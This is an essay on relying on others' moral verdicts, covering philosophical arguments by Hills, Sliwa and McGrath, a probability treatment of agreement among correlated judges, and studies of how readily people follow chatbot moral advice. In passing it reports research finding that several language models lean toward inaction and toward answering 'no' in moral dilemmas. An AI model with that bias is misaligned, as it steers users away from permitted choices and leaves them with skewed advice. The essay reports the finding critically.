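A hospital can vary the facts of a case and watch how a model's verdict changes, but someone who asks a friend for moral advice may have only the friend's answer. Relying on moral testimony means taking another person's moral verdict as a ground for one's own belief, as when she believes an act is wrong because her friend told her so. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls such testimony "pure" when the speaker gives no reasons. A person who simply trusts a verdict given this way defers to the speaker.

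Few people object to deferring to others about facts. Someone who wonders whether to eat fish can take a biologist's word on whether fish suffer. Many philosophers find it odd for her to take anyone's word that eating fish is wrong, and Bernard Williams thought the idea ridiculous. Yet she could gain moral knowledge by trusting a reliable speaker, and people don't usually refuse knowledge.

### Knowing that an act is wrong without understanding why

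Hills argues that deferring to someone can give a person the knowledge that an act is wrong, but usually not an understanding of why. Suppose a doctor tells a new receptionist that it would be wrong to tell a patient's employer about his illness. If the doctor is reliable, the receptionist now knows this. If she also understands that it is wrong because the patient spoke in confidence, she can explain the verdict in her own words and work out that it would be wrong to tell his landlord too, but not the surgeon who will operate on him. Hills treats this understanding as a set of abilities that people acquire mostly through practice, the way they learn to ride a bicycle.

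Understanding helps people judge new cases correctly. Hills thinks it also lets them do the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to acts rightly, but he is not responding to what makes the act right.

In a 2009 article, Hills wrote that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so, and that refusing to is unacceptable. In a 2013 article, she allows more exceptions. A virtuous person might stop after one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop after one should not try to copy her. Similarly, someone with poor moral judgement may do better to follow a good adviser than to work out the answer alone. Hills concludes that deferring to others is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable.

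Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that testimony can convey understanding, since a speaker can explain that an act is wrong because it is cruel. This is true, but it doesn't help someone who hears only the verdict. Her comparison with medical training is more useful for that case. A trainee who asks an experienced colleague about difficult X-rays gradually learns to recognise disease, and someone who often asks a friend whether her emails are rude may learn to notice rudeness herself. So a series of unexplained verdicts might teach a listener something that a single one could not.

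Sliwa also thinks it is odd to worry about how much moral credit a person deserves for acting on advice. If a poor swimmer sees a child drowning and calls to a friend to jump in, what matters is that someone saves the child. This is a good reply when a person must act at once and others will suffer if she gets it wrong. Understanding matters more to someone who will face similar decisions for years, often with nobody to ask.

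### Who is a reliable moral judge?

McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, presents a puzzle for people who believe in objective moral facts. If there are such facts and some are hard to discover, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to them should seem no stranger than deferring to scientists.

In a passage that Sliwa quotes, McGrath says that we cannot measure how accurate someone's moral judgement is because we have no independent access to the moral facts. We can check a weather forecast by waiting to see whether it rains, but to check a moral adviser's answers we have to work out the right answers ourselves, using the same judgement we wanted help with.

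Sliwa points out that a person cannot independently check her own moral judgement either, so the lack of an independent check is no reason to prefer it to a friend's. People also rely on others' eyesight and arithmetic, though they can check these only by using their own eyes and doing the sums themselves. Sliwa argues that to rely on an adviser, a person needs only reason to think he is reliable on the question. She might have seen him judge well before, or know that he has thought hard about the issue.

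This answer works well for everyday questions on which people mostly agree, but it helps less in choosing between advisers who disagree about morality itself. Cholbi argues that what makes someone a moral expert depends on moral theory. A utilitarian, for example, might look for someone who predicts consequences well, while a Kantian might look for someone good at noticing when people use one another. They could choose different experts and both be satisfied.

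One of Sliwa's examples shows when it is sensible to rely on a bare verdict. Susan's friends have been playing pranks on a new girl in her class and insist they are only teasing. Susan knows how the pranks affect the girl but isn't sure whether they amount to bullying. Suppose she asks an outsider whose judgement she trusts, and he says they do. Unlike Susan, he has no motive to excuse her friends, so she has good reason to accept his verdict. If she kept thinking about it alone, she might only find better excuses for them.

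In another case, which Sliwa takes from Hills, Eleanor begins to wonder whether eating meat is wrong. She asks a normally reliable friend, who says it is, and Eleanor believes her. Sliwa thinks this is a mistake because thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about the question. If they are evenly divided and only one answer is right, a thoughtful friend chosen without regard to her views on meat has only a 50% chance of being right, however good her judgement on other matters. Sliwa compares Eleanor to someone who owns a painting that may be by Monet. If the experts are divided, the owner can't settle the question by believing one of them.

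Eleanor's own reasoning may be no more reliable than her friend's, so the example does not show that she should trust herself instead. She should probably remain unsure, but she could still avoid meat as a precaution.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, a reply to McGrath, suggests that moral deference seems suspicious because it is usually deference to an epistemic peer, someone about as well placed to judge as oneself. A person who already has a view should not simply replace it with a peer's. But Susan is not her adviser's peer on this question, because loyalty to her friends makes her judgement less reliable.

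Even a good adviser is sometimes wrong. In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, Harman (2019) proposes that false moral testimony never justifies a false moral belief, because the hearer always has evidence against it. If Susan's adviser had wrongly told her that the pranks were harmless, the girl's distress would have been evidence that he was mistaken. Harman calls the proposal speculative, and it is less convincing for a question like Eleanor's, where the considerations on each side are hard to weigh.

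### What does agreement among judges add?

Someone who is unsure about one adviser can ask another. Take the judge from the earlier example, who condemns 90% of wrong acts and 10% of permissible ones, so that his condemnation raises even odds to 90%. Suppose a second judge has the same error rates and also condemns the act. If the mistakes of one judge are unrelated to the mistakes of the other, the chance that the act is wrong is

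(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.99

If the two judges always make the same mistakes, the second will agree with the first whether or not the first is right, so his agreement leaves the chance that they are right at 90%.

Most real judges fall between these extremes. The table includes judges whose verdicts all come from a shared short cut in half of cases and are independent in the other half. Each individual judge still has the same error rates.

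| How the judges are related | Two condemn the act | Three condemn it | Ten condemn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their mistakes are unrelated | 99% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| A shared short cut determines their verdicts in half of cases | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| They always make the same mistakes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, agreement among ten judges is slightly weaker evidence than agreement among three. Ten independent judges would all condemn a wrong act only about 35% of the time, because at least one would usually make a mistake. The short cut is therefore more likely to have determined the verdicts when ten judges agree than when three do.

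People who share a heuristic are like the judges in the lower rows. Suppose everyone in a town judges a new medical technique by the same unease about unfamiliar things, and this unease is only as reliable as the earlier judge was in unusual cases. One neighbour's condemnation then raises the chance that the technique is wrong from 50% to 60%, and the chance stays at 60% even if a thousand neighbours condemn it for the same reason.

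Asking one AI model the same question ten times adds little for a similar reason. The answers all come from the same parameters, so if training gave the model a mistaken view, that view will probably affect most of them. Repeating the question does show how consistent the model's verdict is.

Models from different companies are more independent, but they can still share biases, such as the preference for inaction and the bias towards "no". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research that tested for these biases in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which come from three companies. If all four advised against reporting a colleague's theft, these biases alone might explain their agreement.

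The same caution applies to a system trained to imitate a particular person. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from the verdicts of one professional ethicist. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that such a program only approximates what its trainer would advise. So a doctor who consults the ethicist and then MedEthEx has not received a second opinion.

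### Do people follow AI moral advice?

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether people follow a chatbot's moral advice more readily when it gives reasons. In May 2023, participants read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then judged whether it was right to push a stranger off a footbridge to do so. ChatGPT had written the advice in December 2022. The researchers showed some participants the advice with its argument and others the advice with the argument deleted. They also told some that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

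The results cover the 1,269 people who could afterwards say who had advised them and what the advice was. The table shows how many thought it was right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
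| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a very large effect, but neither the argument nor the source made a statistically significant difference. Everyone received advice, so the experiment does not show how many people would have approved of pushing without it. Leaving out people who could not remember the advice may also have made its influence look stronger than it would be among less attentive readers.

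People did notice the arguments: they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 out of 6 on average with an argument and 3.29 without one. Krügel and colleagues think that people welcomed an easy way out of a dilemma, then justified their choice to themselves. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave its source less moral authority but found the same text more plausible. The researchers suggest that they found it more plausible to make up for the chatbot's lack of authority.

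Other explanations are possible. People may expect less of a chatbot and so be more impressed when it gives a sensible answer. The footbridge case may also be a poor test of whether reasons matter, because the judgement "it is right to sacrifice one to save five" already contains the main reason for pushing. An argument might make more difference when the important consideration is easy to miss.

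Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found something similar in everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI, but the AI persuaded them just as much. In another study, a language model first gave participants either good advice or inappropriate, rambling advice, and this made no difference to how much its later advice persuaded them. In a third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. People therefore seem to check whether advice is sensible enough, but not whether the adviser is trustworthy.

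This may explain why research on trust seems to conflict with research on persuasion. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. They also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human adviser. But people who say they distrust an adviser may still follow its advice, as Landes and colleagues' participants did.

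When people judge the advice itself, AI often does well. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the study used 900 raters and 50 dilemmas, and ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

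These ratings measure perceived expertise, and raters may be responding partly to how the advice is written. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that 299 American adults who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations more highly than those written by undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the result to style.

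People may trust an adviser more or less than the adviser deserves. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, reports research in which people trusted ethical advice from AI more as they saw more of it. That would be reasonable if they were learning that the advice was good, but familiarity alone could also increase trust.

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, discuss another poor reason for trust: assuming that an intelligent AI must be moral. They cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but attribute this largely to developers' deliberate safety work. A very capable model without that work could give bad advice.

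### What can a recipient check?

Even without hearing the adviser's reasons, a recipient should compare the verdict with what she already knows. In Sliwa's example, a patient should not believe a trusted doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache.

**The record in similar cases** is the most direct evidence, though Landes and colleagues' participants did not appear to use it. A manager who wants advice about treating staff fairly could look at earlier staffing decisions her adviser approved, now that she knows more about how they affected people. But a short record proves little, because an adviser who is wrong a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of getting ten verdicts in a row right. The manager also has to decide which verdicts were right, so if she and her adviser share a prejudice, his record will look better to her than it is.

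A summary of the record can also hide mistakes. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Someone who saw only the correlation might trust the models' ratings of how serious a wrong was, which were poor by the standard of those 940 people.

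**Stability under rewording** is easy to test with a chatbot. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister can describe the quarrel from her own point of view, then start a new conversation and describe it from her sister's. If the chatbot's verdict favours whichever sister is telling the story, she has little reason to rely on either verdict. The test is harder to run on a friend, who will remember the first version. It also doesn't reveal mistakes the adviser makes in every version, or important facts the woman leaves out of both.

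**Independence from other judges** depends on how the judges reached their verdicts. The recipient can ask each judge separately, without revealing what the others said, since people readily adopt a verdict they have read. She can also choose judges with different interests and backgrounds. Parents deciding how to divide an inheritance might ask both an old family friend and someone who doesn't know the children. But she cannot see directly whether the judges' mistakes are related. People from different backgrounds may share a heuristic, and two judges may agree because both are right.

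**How familiar the case is** helps to show whether the adviser's experience applies. A nurse who has cared for many dying patients has probably learned which ways of giving bad news are cruel. Her experience may be much less relevant to whether a hospital should let an AI system deliver the news. But familiarity does not guarantee a good verdict, because people who grow used to an unjust practice can stop noticing what is wrong with it. A case may also look familiar but differ in one important detail. And an unfamiliar case can still be easy to judge.

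A case that is rare in life may be common in a language model's training text. Krügel and colleagues report that later versions of ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer advised for or against the sacrifice. But they warn that a chatbot may not recognise the moral problems in everyday decisions. A user who has seen a chatbot handle the trolley case cautiously still does not know how it would respond if she asked for help writing a reference for a colleague and mentioned in passing that he had once falsified his records.
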